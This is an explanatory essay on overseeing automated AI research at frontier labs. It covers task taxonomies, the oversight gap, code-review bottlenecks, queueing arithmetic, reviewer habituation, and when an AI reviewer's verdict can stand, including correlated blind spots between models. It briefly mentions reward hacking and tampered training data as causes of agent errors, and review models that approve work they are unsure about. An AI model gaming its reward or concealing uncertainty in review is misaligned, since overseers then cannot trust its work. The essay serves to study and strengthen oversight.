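# Which Parts of Oversight Could Keep Pace with Automated AI Research

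## What there is to oversee in AI research

Oversight of AI research means understanding how a company develops its AI models, and using that understanding to steer, correct or stop the work. For most of the field's history, this happened as part of the research itself, because people wrote the code, ran the experiments, read the results and caught each other's mistakes along the way. Since about 2025, the frontier labs, meaning the few companies with the most capable models, have been giving much of this work to research agents, which are AI systems that write code, run experiments or analyse results over many steps with little human input. The agents run largely on the labs' own models, so AI does a growing part of building its successors.

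Agents work quickly, and a lab can run thousands of them at once. METR, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), put progress at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, at about twice its earlier rate, but people read no faster than before. It is hard to say whether checking can keep up with "AI research" as a whole, because the phrase covers everything from choosing a topic to repairing a crashed computer cluster.

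### One project, phase by phase

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, lists more than sixty tasks in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. O\*NET is an American database that breaks about 1,000 occupations down into tasks. Its entry for computer scientists is so broad that almost anything a programmer does would fit, so Epoch AI wrote a more detailed list for AI labs alone.

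A project that Anthropic published in April 2026 passes through all six. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes it as the company's first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project from end to end. The question was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day stand in the weak model's place. The floor in this experiment is the score that the weak model gets by itself. The ceiling is the score of the strong model after training on correct answers. A method of supervision earns credit for the share of the distance it covers:

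share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor is 60 and the ceiling is 80 (invented numbers), a method that reaches 64.6 has recovered 23% of the gap between them, and one that reaches 79.4 has recovered 97%.

The *decide* phase covers what to work on, what to continue and where to put staff and computing power. In Anthropic's project, people picked the problem. *Design* turns a question into experiments and engineering plans. The agents proposed their own hypotheses and designed every experiment, although people had already written the scoring rule. *Build* means writing code and assembling datasets. Epoch AI divides the *run* phase into watching runs in progress, keeping the hardware healthy and keeping finished models available to users. Anthropic's agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing.

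The next phase is to *analyse* the results. The agents had recovered 97% of the distance between floor and ceiling, while two human researchers had recovered about 23% in roughly a week. This phase also includes asking how far a result generalises, and this one did not transfer cleanly to models at production scale. *Communicate* covers findings, feedback and status reports. The agents shared their findings with other agents working in parallel, which used them in their next attempts.

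An error in one phase often surfaces in another. Suppose a mistake in the build phase had let some of the correct answers into the training data, though nothing suggests this happened. The strong model's score would have risen towards the ceiling because of the leak, and this would have looked like a success in the analysis. A reviewer might have caught the mistake by reading the code, but would have had little chance of catching it from the final score alone. A summary from an agent that had missed the mistake would not have helped.

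Agents have only recently taken on a share of this work. In Epoch AI's 2024 *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, researchers described their job as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and results. They came up with hypotheses quickly and spent most of their time on implementation. Most of what agents have since taken over is implementation.

Epoch AI also rates each task from 0 to 5 by how much of it current AI does:

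| Level | What AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Everything |
| 1, marginal | Helps now and then with a lookup or some polishing | Works as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drives most of the work and reviews all of it |
| 3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Makes the calls and stitches the pieces together |
| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects course, approves the output |
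| 5, autonomous | Does the task from end to end | Little or nothing |

The step from level 3 to level 4 probably matters most for oversight. Up to level 3, a person handles the pieces of the work and learns what is in them along the way. At level 4, the person mainly sees the finished output, so checking the work becomes a separate task that someone has to set aside time for.

Epoch AI concedes that the ratings on the scale are quite subjective, and that the list describes research as humans organise it. Agents that exchange information differently may never need to write a memo of key takeaways, for instance, and future systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble any task on the list.

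### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) says that someone has oversight of the research process to the extent that they understand it and exercise informed control over it to get the outputs they want. Oversight requires both, so a manager who can stop any project but cannot follow what the projects do has little of it. A junior researcher who sees exactly what is wrong but is ignored does not have much more.

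They then distinguish three quantities. Oversight demand is the amount of oversight the process needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to provide it, including expertise, labour and monitoring tools. The third quantity is the oversight that actually takes place. The oversight gap is demand minus actual oversight, rather than demand minus capacity, because a lab may leave capacity unused to save money or through negligence.

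Suppose a team's work needs 40 hours of careful review a week. Its reviewers could supply 30 hours, but under deadline pressure they supply 20. Hiring or better tools might close half of the 20-hour gap, but the other half is a matter of priorities, which no tool will fix. In practice, nobody can state demand this precisely, because people disagree about how much delay a given amount of safety is worth. Chan and colleagues therefore track changes in demand rather than its absolute level.

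Automation could narrow the gap between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Agents that take over routine coding leave people more time for oversight. They also produce more records than a human colleague does, including logs, written reasoning, and the numerical activity inside the model. A lab can monitor an agent around the clock, which employees would not accept. AI could also speed up the development of oversight tools, which might check work better than people do or more cheaply. And a more capable model may make fewer mistakes, which would reduce the need for oversight.

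There are more reasons on the other side, and several reinforce each other. Agents produce more code, experiments and decisions per hour, all of which may need review. Their results may be harder to understand, for example because they rest on unfamiliar mathematics. A lab that needs fewer researchers has fewer people to review the work, and those who stay may lose the detailed knowledge of the code that helps them notice problems. A faster pace makes carelessness more likely. It also raises the stakes, since a decision to develop the next model may bring a larger jump in ability than it used to. AI systems may err more often than people do, because of lack of skill, tampered training data, or reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the task was for. Finally, if a handful of people can run a lab, fewer people are involved in a decision to develop something dangerous,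 and society has less of a check on it.

The saved time is the weakest of the hopeful reasons. Chan and colleagues themselves note that researchers could use it to make models more capable, which would increase the demand for oversight. The logs are a stronger reason, but they add only to oversight capacity, and somebody or something still has to read them. The other two reasons, the tools and the falling error rate, are questions of fact. To investigate them, Chan and colleagues propose marking each piece of AI-produced work with the level of oversight it received and counting the defects that turn up later. They regard this as the most laborious of the oversight measures they recommend to companies. The best-known figures from 2026 instead mainly concern how much work there is to oversee.

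### How far automation had gone in 2026

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. This share counts only code that was added to the shared codebase. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives the company leadership's higher figure, which also counts scripts and experimental code.

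The share of code written by AI is a measure that counts trivial and critical lines equally. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in October 2025 that because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code, the gain in engineers' productivity might be less than twofold even at a share of 90%. Anthropic's figures for code volume raise the same doubt. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the true gain. In March, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that AI had raised their output about fourfold, which Anthropic suspects was also somewhat high.

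In an analysis that some of his METR colleagues dispute, Thomas Kwa considers what would happen if every unit of code needed a fixed amount of planning and discussion. If coding used to take half of an engineer's time, even instant coding could then only double the amount of code. The amount actually rose eightfold, so engineers must be spending less planning and discussion on each unit, and they are presumably merging a good deal of code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

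That is a reason to discount the figure as a measure of productivity, but much less so as a measure of reviewers' workload, because reviewers have to look at low-value changes too, at least for long enough to see that they are harmless. If each line were as likely to contain a defect as in 2024, there would be eight times as many defects per engineer to find, and the defect rate would have to fall to an eighth of its 2024 level to offset the increase.

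Anthropic's other figure is meant to cover research as a whole. Claude "leads" (level 4 in Epoch AI's terms) 26% of the company's AI research and development work, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) and press reports on it. The share started at 1%, which Soni (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, dates to March. Soni adds that, as of August, AI collaborated on more than 90% of the work and was fully autonomous in none of it.

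IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured the share of its internal AI research and development led by Claude, which was under 1% in February. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then examined how staff carry out these tasks and how much AI takes part, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels of AI involvement.

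One Claude graded the role of another, and the two may share blind spots. The sample also excludes work that left no written trace. The most important limit is the definition of level 4. A person still supervises and approves the work at that level, so the 26% is the share of work in which the human role has shrunk to oversight. The level does not measure how thorough that oversight was, which could range from an hour's reading to a quick glance before approval.

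OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in the company's research organisation as of mid-August. Before June, total agent runtime was below the human total. OpenAI counts every eight hours of agent runtime as one workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the ratio therefore comes to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, spread over many agents running at once, including helpers that agents start themselves. An hour of runtime counts the same whether it ended in a discovery or a dead end. On the human side, OpenAI counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and infrastructure staff. Its records cover most but not all agent use.

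Anthropic has a similar ratio. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked in August. The two companies count different agents against different groups of staff, so these ratios don't show that Anthropic is twice as automated as OpenAI.

How OpenAI's agents spend their effort may be more informative than the ratio. The company sorted their output by Epoch AI's phases. Every category grew between January and August. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January, and technical help and the monitoring of runs have grown markedly since then. High-level planning remained a very small fraction. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. According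 to OpenAI, people still choose research priorities, judge which ideas and findings deserve more work, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

All these numbers come from the companies they describe. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described public knowledge of the subject as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases. The autumn's figures are more complete than any earlier ones, but releasing them was still voluntary.

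### Five oversight functions

Labs check AI research at several points, and the checks have little in common beyond their purpose. An oversight function is one kind of check, with its own material to examine, decision to make and deadline to meet. The times below are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Function | What the reviewer looks at | Decision | Deadline | Cost of a miss | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
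| Code review | A proposed change to the shared code | Whether the change may merge | Minutes to hours, as other work waits for it | A bug or security hole, or experiments that measure the wrong thing | Usually easy: take the change out. Harder once results depend on it |
| Experiment approval | The plan of an experiment, and later its result | Whether to spend computing power on it, and whether to believe the outcome | Hours to days | Wasted computing, or a false finding under later projects | The computing is gone. A lab can withdraw a finding, if someone notices |
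| Evaluation design | A test of what a model can do or tends to do, with its scoring rule | Whether the test measures the right thing, and what counts as a pass | Weeks, before the model is ready for testing | Every verdict that relies on the test inherits its flaw | A lab can fix and rerun the test, but not always reverse what it did on the old scores |
| Monitoring | Training runs and agents' actions while they happen | Whether to continue, stop or call a person | Seconds for an action, minutes to hours for a run | A ruined run, deleted data, a break-in | Partial: a run can restart from a saved copy, but a leaked secret stays leaked |
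| Capability gating | The evidence about a model's abilities and safeguards | Whether the lab may train it further, use it internally or release it | Days to weeks | A dangerous model in use | Internal use can stop. Nobody can recall model weights that the public has downloaded |

The oversight functions are spread unevenly across Epoch AI's phases. Code review happens in the build phase and monitoring in the run phase. Experiment approval happens twice, before a run and again during analysis. A capability gate is a *decide* task with unusually high stakes. No function belongs only to the communicate phase. This is a little worrying because most reviewers rely on someone's account of the work, and agents increasingly write those accounts.

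### Assisting, screening, deciding

AI can take part in any of these functions to three degrees. When AI *assists*, a person reviews every case and gives the verdict, using a summary or a list of suspected problems from the model. When AI *screens*, the model checks every case and passes only the suspicious ones to people. When AI *decides*, its verdict stands and no person repeats the review. Handing a case from an automated check to a person is called escalation. Screening relies on it, and a system that decides may still use it for cases it cannot settle.

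Suppose a model reviews 1,000 code changes, 20 of which have a serious defect, and flags 50, including 15 of the defective ones. If the model assists, people read all 1,000 changes and have some chance of finding the five defects it missed. If it screens, people read only the 50 flagged changes. They can clear the 35 false alarms, but the five missed defects go through unseen. If it decides, the same five defects go through, and the 35 sound changes are rejected with no person to overrule the model. Screening saves 95% of the reading, but it protects against the defects the model misses no better than letting the model decide.

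These degrees describe who checks the work, whereas Epoch AI's levels describe who does it. When Claude leads a task, a person may still read every line of the output. If an AI screens the output instead, no person sees most of it, and the human approval that belongs to level 4 involves little human review. Chan and colleagues suggest that labs keep permission lists, which set out the actions AI systems may take and how much human approval each one requires. Such a list would have to be detailed, because the degree of delegation can vary within a single function. A lab might let a model decide on changes to documentation and have it screen changes to ordinary tools, while a person, with the model's help, still reads each change to the code that trains the next model.

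## When human review becomes the limiting step

A lab can have enough reviewers to check everything its agents produce and still lose most of its speed to review. Review latency is the time from when work is ready for review to when the verdict arrives. Throughput is the number of verdicts per day. A team that returns 100 verdicts a day, each a week after submission, may have all the throughput it needs, but every change still waits a week.

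Latency does the most harm when review is blocking, meaning that work can't continue until the review finishes. Under non-blocking review, work continues while the review runs, so a late approval does little harm. After a late rejection, however, someone has to undo the mistake and everything that agents have built on it. Code review at software companies is usually blocking, and Monperrus (2026) writes in *The End of Code Review* that the wait for useful feedback routinely exceeds 24 hours and can stretch to days.

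### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the gain from speeding up only part of a process:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time taken by the part that was sped up, and s is how many times faster that part has become.

A ten-day research cycle might consist of eight days of work and two of review. If agents do the work 20 times faster, it takes 0.4 days and the whole cycle takes 2.4, a speedup of about 4.2. Even infinitely fast agents would leave the two days of review, so the speedup can't exceed 5.

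Review used to take a fifth of this cycle and now takes five sixths. Making the agents twice as fast again would save 0.2 days, whereas halving the review time would save a full day. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law to explain why human code review became "a new bottleneck" as its staff pushed more code through the organisation.

The calculation assumes that review takes two days however quickly the work comes in. This is probably too optimistic, because agents that finish sooner also submit more often, which makes the reviewers' queue longer.

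### Why queues lengthen before capacity runs out

Suppose a reviewer can clear 10 changes a day. In the simplest queue model, changes arrive at random, the reviewer takes them in order, and the time each one needs varies at random around an average. The average latency in days is then

latency = 1 / (changes cleared per day − changes arriving per day)

| Changes arriving per day | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average latency | Changes waiting or under review |
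|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |
| 10 or more | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

The last column follows from Little's law, under which the average number of items in a queue equals the arrival rate times the average time each item spends in it.

When arrivals rise from 8 to 9.5 a day, the work increases by 19% but the latency quadruples, even though the reviewer still has spare time. Hours left idle on a quiet morning can't be saved for the twelve changes that come in after lunch. With 20% slack, the reviewer works off such a burst fairly soon, but with 5% the next burst usually arrives first. At 10 arrivals a day there is no slack, so the backlog from each burst stays and the queue keeps growing.

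Waits on real teams can be longer than in the model because agents that finish overnight submit in batches, or shorter because colleagues can take over from an overloaded reviewer. The model also assumes that reviewers never hurry, which may be its least realistic assumption.

Almost all of the two days of review in the ten-day cycle could be waiting. If a reviewer receives 9.5 changes a day and can clear 10, each change takes a tenth of a day to review, on average, and waits in the queue for the other 1.9 days. If the reviewer could clear 12 a day, review latency would fall from two days to 0.4, and the 2.4-day cycle would shrink to 0.8 days. A little extra capacity therefore shortens the cycle considerably, at least until the agents produce enough additional changes to use it up.

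### The bottleneck argument

Anthropic expects that people will stop writing code and only review it, and that if they cannot keep up with Claude, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development". The argument behind this has four premises:

1. The output of automated research grows fast.
2. People's capacity to review it grows slowly.
3. The work cannot go on until the review is finished.
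4. Nothing can take the place of human review.

If all four hold, reviewers set the pace of research, and faster agents only lengthen the queue.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) expresses the first half of the argument mathematically. The load on reviewers is the number of items times the time each one needs. If the load grows by a fixed percentage a year while capacity grows by a fixed amount, the load eventually exceeds capacity from any starting point. Extra capacity delays this surprisingly little. If capacity is otherwise constant, doubling it postpones the overload by the time the load takes to double, which is 2.6 years at 30% growth a year. At the same growth rate, a one-time 95% cut in the load postpones it by 11.4 years. Halving a moderate growth rate, by contrast, roughly doubles the time left.

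The premise about output looks safe. Most of the eightfold rise in code merged per engineer at Anthropic came in two quarters. According to Kwa, the multiple over the old baseline was 2.5 in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 in the next and 8 in the one after that. At this rate, the review load would catch up with a doubled review team in less than four months. Two quarters are a short record, and some of the increase may be padding. In an early-2025 METR experiment, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code had become 1.83 times as wordy, Kwa's rough central estimate, the real increase would be 4.4-fold, though reviewers would still have to read the padding.

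The growth is smaller outside the labs. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 measurements of more than 10,000 developers by Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes, and the average change was 154% larger, so they merged about five times as many changed lines. Review time rose by 91%, which could mean closer reading, longer waits or both.

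Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, gets far larger numbers by counting everything agents write. If 10,000 agents each produce 1,000 tokens a second (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), they produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand researchers who each spent 40 hours a week reading at 250 words a minute would together read about 100 million words a day, averaged over all seven days. The agents would therefore write roughly 10,000 times as much as the researchers could read. If the number of agents grows with the world's computing capacity, that ratio reaches a million within four years.

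The estimate is rough, but even at a tenth of the assumed speed, the gap would still be a factor of 1,000. A more serious problem with the estimate is that most of this text never needs a reader. It includes abandoned drafts, reasoning and failed attempts, and no lab ever read all of its human researchers' private notes either. Reviewers need to see the work that other work will rely on. The eightfold increase in merged code is a better guide to the growth of that work, though it leaves out the experiments. Lermen's calculation does show that people can't monitor agents by reading everything they write, so something has to select or summarise the text before a person reads it.

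People's capacity to review is harder to pin down, because a lab can shift staff from writing to reviewing. Monperrus cites research that developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review. Reviewing eight times as much code at the same speed and with the same care would take 80 to 120% of their hours. A lab could therefore almost absorb Anthropic's increase if its engineers did little except review, but they would have no time left for a further increase. The quality of review might also fall. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, built a causal model of code review from software developers' blog posts and Reddit threads. In these accounts, spending more time on review reduces the motivation to do it properly, and spending less time writing code weakens the skill that review depends on. The accounts are evidence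 of what developers believe, not measurements of these effects.

Labs have some choice over whether work must wait for review. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built an internal software product without writing any code by hand. Three engineers, later seven, merged about 1,500 changes in five months. People's capacity to check the product became the bottleneck, so the team made human review optional and kept very few checks that could block a merge. Lopopolo's reason is that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". But for a time the team spent every Friday cleaning up sloppy code from the agents, until it gave that work to agents too.

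Whether blocking a change until it is reviewed saves time depends on how much damage a bad change does and how long the wait is. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one change in 50 is bad, review always catches it, and undoing it after it has merged takes five days. Non-blocking review then loses an average of 0.1 days per change, less than the half-day wait for a reviewer who is busy 80% of the time. If a bad change instead ruins a 30-day training run, the average loss is 0.6 days, so blocking saves time. But once the wait grows to two days, letting the change through loses less time. A long queue therefore gives a lab a reason to stop blocking even the changes that most need review before they merge. This comparison leaves out damage that extra work can't repair, such as a leaked secret.

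Monperrus rejects the remaining premise, that nothing can replace human review, and argues that agents can already find defects, enforce standards and explain changes at lower cost than human reviewers. Having agents write code that people must then approve is "a dead end", because the queue grows whenever coding gets faster and review becomes a formality. Naito objects that a checker that is sometimes wrong needs checking too, as long as a person is accountable for the result. This is true, but people could test the automated reviewer on a sample of cases, which takes far less time than repeating every review. Whether they can rely on its verdicts depends on how often it errs, and on which cases.

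Labs have started to rely on AI models to review code. An automated Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change at Anthropic before it can merge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher known as roon, who recalls that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations ago. Roon writes that there is now "really no choice" but to have another copy of the model read it.

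So the first two premises mostly hold, while the other two describe decisions that a lab can change, as Anthropic's figure illustrates. The figure counts only code that passed whatever review there was. Review may well have limited the increase, but for that much code to get through, engineers must have spent more hours reviewing, given each line less attention, or left more of the checking to Claude.

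### Compute may bind first

Computing power also limits research. An experiment that needs three days on a cluster takes that long no matter who wrote the code. If three of the eight working days in the earlier example are computing time, agents can shorten only the other five. The cycle then takes 0.25 + 3 + 2 = 5.25 days, a speedup of 1.9 instead of 4.2. Review is now well under half of the cycle, and eliminating review would raise the speedup only to 3.1. The lab can get the same gain by having reviewers read the code while the experiment runs, except for the time spent reviewing the results, which has to wait until the end.

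Kwa uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt for the overall effect:

pace of research = (researchers' speedup)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

In Kwa's simplest model, eight times as much code makes researchers 2.8 times as productive. If computing power stays the same, this speeds up research as a whole by a factor of only 1.8. Researchers would need to be 3.5 times as productive to double the pace. Anthropic's own assessments have been similar. In April 2026, the company put its acceleration "well short of" a doubling. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August the company described its research as significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. In October, METR estimated about a doubling.

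A compute limit could explain why eight times the code came with only twice the progress, but so could low-value code or slow review. OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will become the main bottlenecks, and that compute may matter more as those bottlenecks disappear. Compute and review can also both be limits within one lab, since a team that trains large models may wait mainly for machines while a team that writes tools may wait mainly for reviewers.

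A shortage of compute would limit the number of large training runs, but it would not close the oversight gap, because agents can write a great deal of code, analysis and plans between runs. People would still have to decide how much of that to read.

### Review that no longer slows anything

Overloaded reviewers can also lower their standards. The queue then stays short, and the lab's records still show a human approval on every change. Research doesn't slow down as the bottleneck argument predicts, but the lab has lost the check that review was meant to provide.

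Evidence on how time pressure affects review predates AI agents. Naito cites a study of patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application. They searched less for prior art and granted more patents, and those patents were less often valid.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar drift in code review. They followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' changes to open-source projects during seven months of 2025, and compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Reviewers made 22% fewer comments on specific lines in their last tenth of reviews than in their first tenth. Yet the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

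These reviews became slower and apparently shallower. Yu and colleagues think most of the extra hours were spent waiting in a queue. A lab that took long review times as a sign of care would have been wrong.

The agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly, but they found that approvals rose with a reviewer's experience rather than with the calendar date, which is some evidence that better agents are not the whole explanation. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

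Agarwal and colleagues found an apparently opposite trend in their sample of open-source projects. More than half of merged agent changes had no human review in mid-2025, but by early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for changes written by people. The two results are compatible, because a project can have someone review every change while the reviews become more cursory. The developer who set the agent to work was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent changes, while 21.5% of human changes had no second reader. Agent changes get more independent review than human ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

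Open-source volunteers may behave differently from a lab's paid staff, and the agents of 2025 were much weaker than today's. Still, reviewers under time pressure will probably skim rather than let a queue grow for weeks, especially if most of what they have read was fine. A lab can test this by planting known defects in the queue and counting how many its reviewers catch.

### Four responses

A lab whose agents produce more than its people can review can add reviewers, review only a selection, automate the review, or slow the work. Suppose a reviewer can clear 10 changes a day and has been receiving 9.5, and the agents' output then doubles to 19. The responses are compared below using the same queue model, with invented proportions for the selection and the screening.

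| Response | What happens to the 19 daily changes | Latency of human review | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add reviewers | A second reviewer takes half of them | 2 days, as before | Another reviewer, and two more at the next doubling |
| Review a selection | A person reads 8 and the other 11 merge unread | 0.5 days | Defects in the 11 go through |
| Automate review | A model checks all 19 and passes 2 to a person | About an hour of an eight-hour day | Defects the model misses go through |
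| Slow the work | Agents submit only 8 | 0.5 days | The lab gives up 11 changes a day |

Adding reviewers is the only response that maintains output while a human still reads every change. It works well for a team just short of review capacity, where a few more reviews a day remove most of the wait. It works poorly against sustained growth. Anthropic's eightfold increase is also per engineer, so new engineers who direct their own agents add as much extra code as everyone else. To reduce the load, the lab would have to hire people who mainly review and who know the code well enough to notice what is wrong with it.

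Reviewers who check only some changes can pick the riskiest ones or pick at random. Developers in the material that Agarwal and colleagues collected report that requiring human sign-off only for important changes shortens waits, while requiring it for every change lengthens them. Selecting by risk focuses review on the changes where mistakes would do the most harm, but it depends on recognising those changes beforehand. An edit to a data-loading script can look harmless and still spoil an experiment as thoroughly as a change to the training code.

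A random sample doesn't require that foresight. If a fraction f of all items is faulty, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one faulty item is

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n

Bodkin and colleagues use this calculation to plan spot checks of whether staff understand their own projects, and it applies equally to code. At a failure rate of 25%, 17 checks give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At 5%, it takes 90 checks. This number hardly depends on how many changes there are in total, so a lab can learn about as much from 90 checks on a million changes as from 90 on ten thousand. Sampling is therefore one of the few human checks that need not take more work as output rises. But it only shows whether something is going wrong in general, and leaves nearly all the individual defects in place. If 500 of 10,000 changes are faulty, a sample of 90 will turn up four or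 five of them.

Automated review removes most of the wait, since a model can respond within minutes and a lab can run more copies as the volume grows. Developers disagree more about its effect on quality. Some say that it catches defects people overlook, while others say that it finds matters of style and misses the difficult bugs. Even Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architectures and code that legally requires a responsible person. The proposal therefore combines automated review with human approval of selected changes, and it still requires a way to tell which changes are high-risk.

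Naito's mathematics favours slowing the work, because this limits how fast the load grows. Naito considers patent offices, courts and journals, which cannot control how much the public submits, but a lab can control its load by deciding how many agents to run. It could, for instance, let agents start new work only while fewer than 20 changes are waiting for review. This would keep the queue short without rushing reviewers. A lab in a race with others will be reluctant to lose output this way, but outside rules could impose waits on all of them.

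Limiting one project may also just move the work to another. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. Over the following week, the computing power used for training experiments with those models fell by 59.2%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. The restriction served its purpose of containing a particular model, but it would have done little to relieve reviewers unless the other experiments needed less review. A cap meant to protect reviewers' time has to cover everything the same people review.

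## When an AI reviewer's verdict can stand

Automated review shortens the queue only if people don't repeat every review. A lab therefore has to decide for which kinds of work it will accept a model's verdict as final, and what evidence it needs first. A trusted model is one that the lab has enough evidence to rely on for a given kind of review without having a person repeat it.

### What trust requires

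A lab has grounds to trust an AI reviewer only after measuring how many of the lab's own bugs it catches. Neither excellent coding nor good behaviour is enough, because a model can write excellent code, follow every instruction, never do anything harmful, and still overlook a third of the defects. Two labs could use the same model as a reviewer, and only the one that had tested it would have grounds to trust it.

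Trust also applies to a model's work on a particular task rather than to the model as a whole. A model that catches nearly every error in data-loading code may miss most flaws in experimental design. The lab could then let the model's verdict stand on the code but not on the design.

For an AI reviewer's verdict to stand on a given task, the evidence must support three conditions. The reviewer must be competent: it must catch enough defects without rejecting too much sound work. It must be honest about what it found, including when it could not tell. And its errors must differ from the author's, since an author and a reviewer that misread an instruction in the same way will agree on the wrong code.

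Even Monperrus, who wants agents to replace human reviewers, sees problems with honesty and shared errors. A person who is unsure about a change will usually say so, whereas a language model may approve it. Monperrus suggests training AI reviewers to abstain when they don't know, and testing whether their stated confidence matches how often they are right. A model family that tends to write a certain kind of security hole may also overlook it when reviewing code.

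Some writers call a model "trusted" only if it is too weak to deceive the people who rely on it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses the word similarly, with trusted weaker models supervising untrusted stronger ones. Under this definition, the reviewer is always weaker than the model whose work it reviews, so it is easier to believe that the reviewer is honest but harder to make it competent. If trust instead depends on evidence about a task, the reviewer can be weaker, equally capable or stronger.

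### The arithmetic of screening

Suppose agents submit 1,000 changes, of which 20 are bad. A model screens them and flags 90% of the bad changes and 5% of the good ones. People then read only the 67 flagged changes, 18 bad and 49 good, instead of all 1,000. If they catch 90% of the bad ones, they stop about 16. About four bad changes get through, two because the model missed them and about two because people cleared them. The combined catch rate is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

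At ten times the volume, 200 changes are bad and the same process lets 38 of them through. To let only four through, the lab would need a combined catch rate of 98%. Even with a perfect screening model, the combined rate can't exceed 90% if people catch only 90% of the bad changes they read, so both stages would have to catch about 99%. People would also have ten times as much to read.

If the agents instead made fewer mistakes, and only 20 of the 10,000 changes were bad, about four would slip through, as before. But the model would flag 499 good changes along with 18 bad ones. Reviewers would find a real defect in one of every 29 changes they opened, compared with more than one in four at the start. A queue of almost entirely false alarms would probably strengthen the drift towards approval that Yu and colleagues found among open-source reviewers.

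If the model decided alone, only the two bad changes it missed would go through, because nobody would overrule it on the other two. The lab would also reject 49 good changes per 1,000. These rejections are a serious burden if each change belongs to a person who has waited a day for the verdict, but a minor one if an agent can answer the objection within minutes. However, every resubmission gives a bad change another chance of approval. If the reviewer's misses were independent across attempts, a bad change would have a 41% chance of approval within five attempts. The lab would have to limit the number of attempts or escalate to a person after the second rejection.

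A catch rate of 90% is optimistic for subtle defects. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Shen, Zhang and Wang had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a web framework. All the patches had passed a benchmark's own tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The reviewers could run the code and write their own tests. Opus, the largest of the three models, accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort, the best result of any setting. The reviewers wrongly flagged between 6% and 20% of the correct patches. At Opus's best catch rate of 55%, the screen in the example would flag 11 of the 20 bad changes. People would stop ten of those, so ten of the 20 would still go through.

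These patches were hard by design because ordinary tests had already filtered out the obvious failures. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the task description may not require what the failing test checks, so some of the apparent misses may have been reasonable verdicts. Still, the results are far enough from 90% that a lab shouldn't assume such a rate without measuring it.

The reviews were cheap, at about nine cents each for Opus, so a lab could afford several for every change. This would solve much of the problem if the reviewers made different mistakes.

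### Shared blind spots

Suppose two reviewers each miss a share m of the bad changes. The correlation ρ between their misses is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The share that both reviewers miss is then

joint miss rate = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If two reviewers each miss 10% of bad changes, the share that gets past both is 1% when their errors are independent and 5.5% when their errors have a correlation of 0.5. With that correlation, the second reviewer still catches 90% of all bad changes, but only 45% of those the first one missed.

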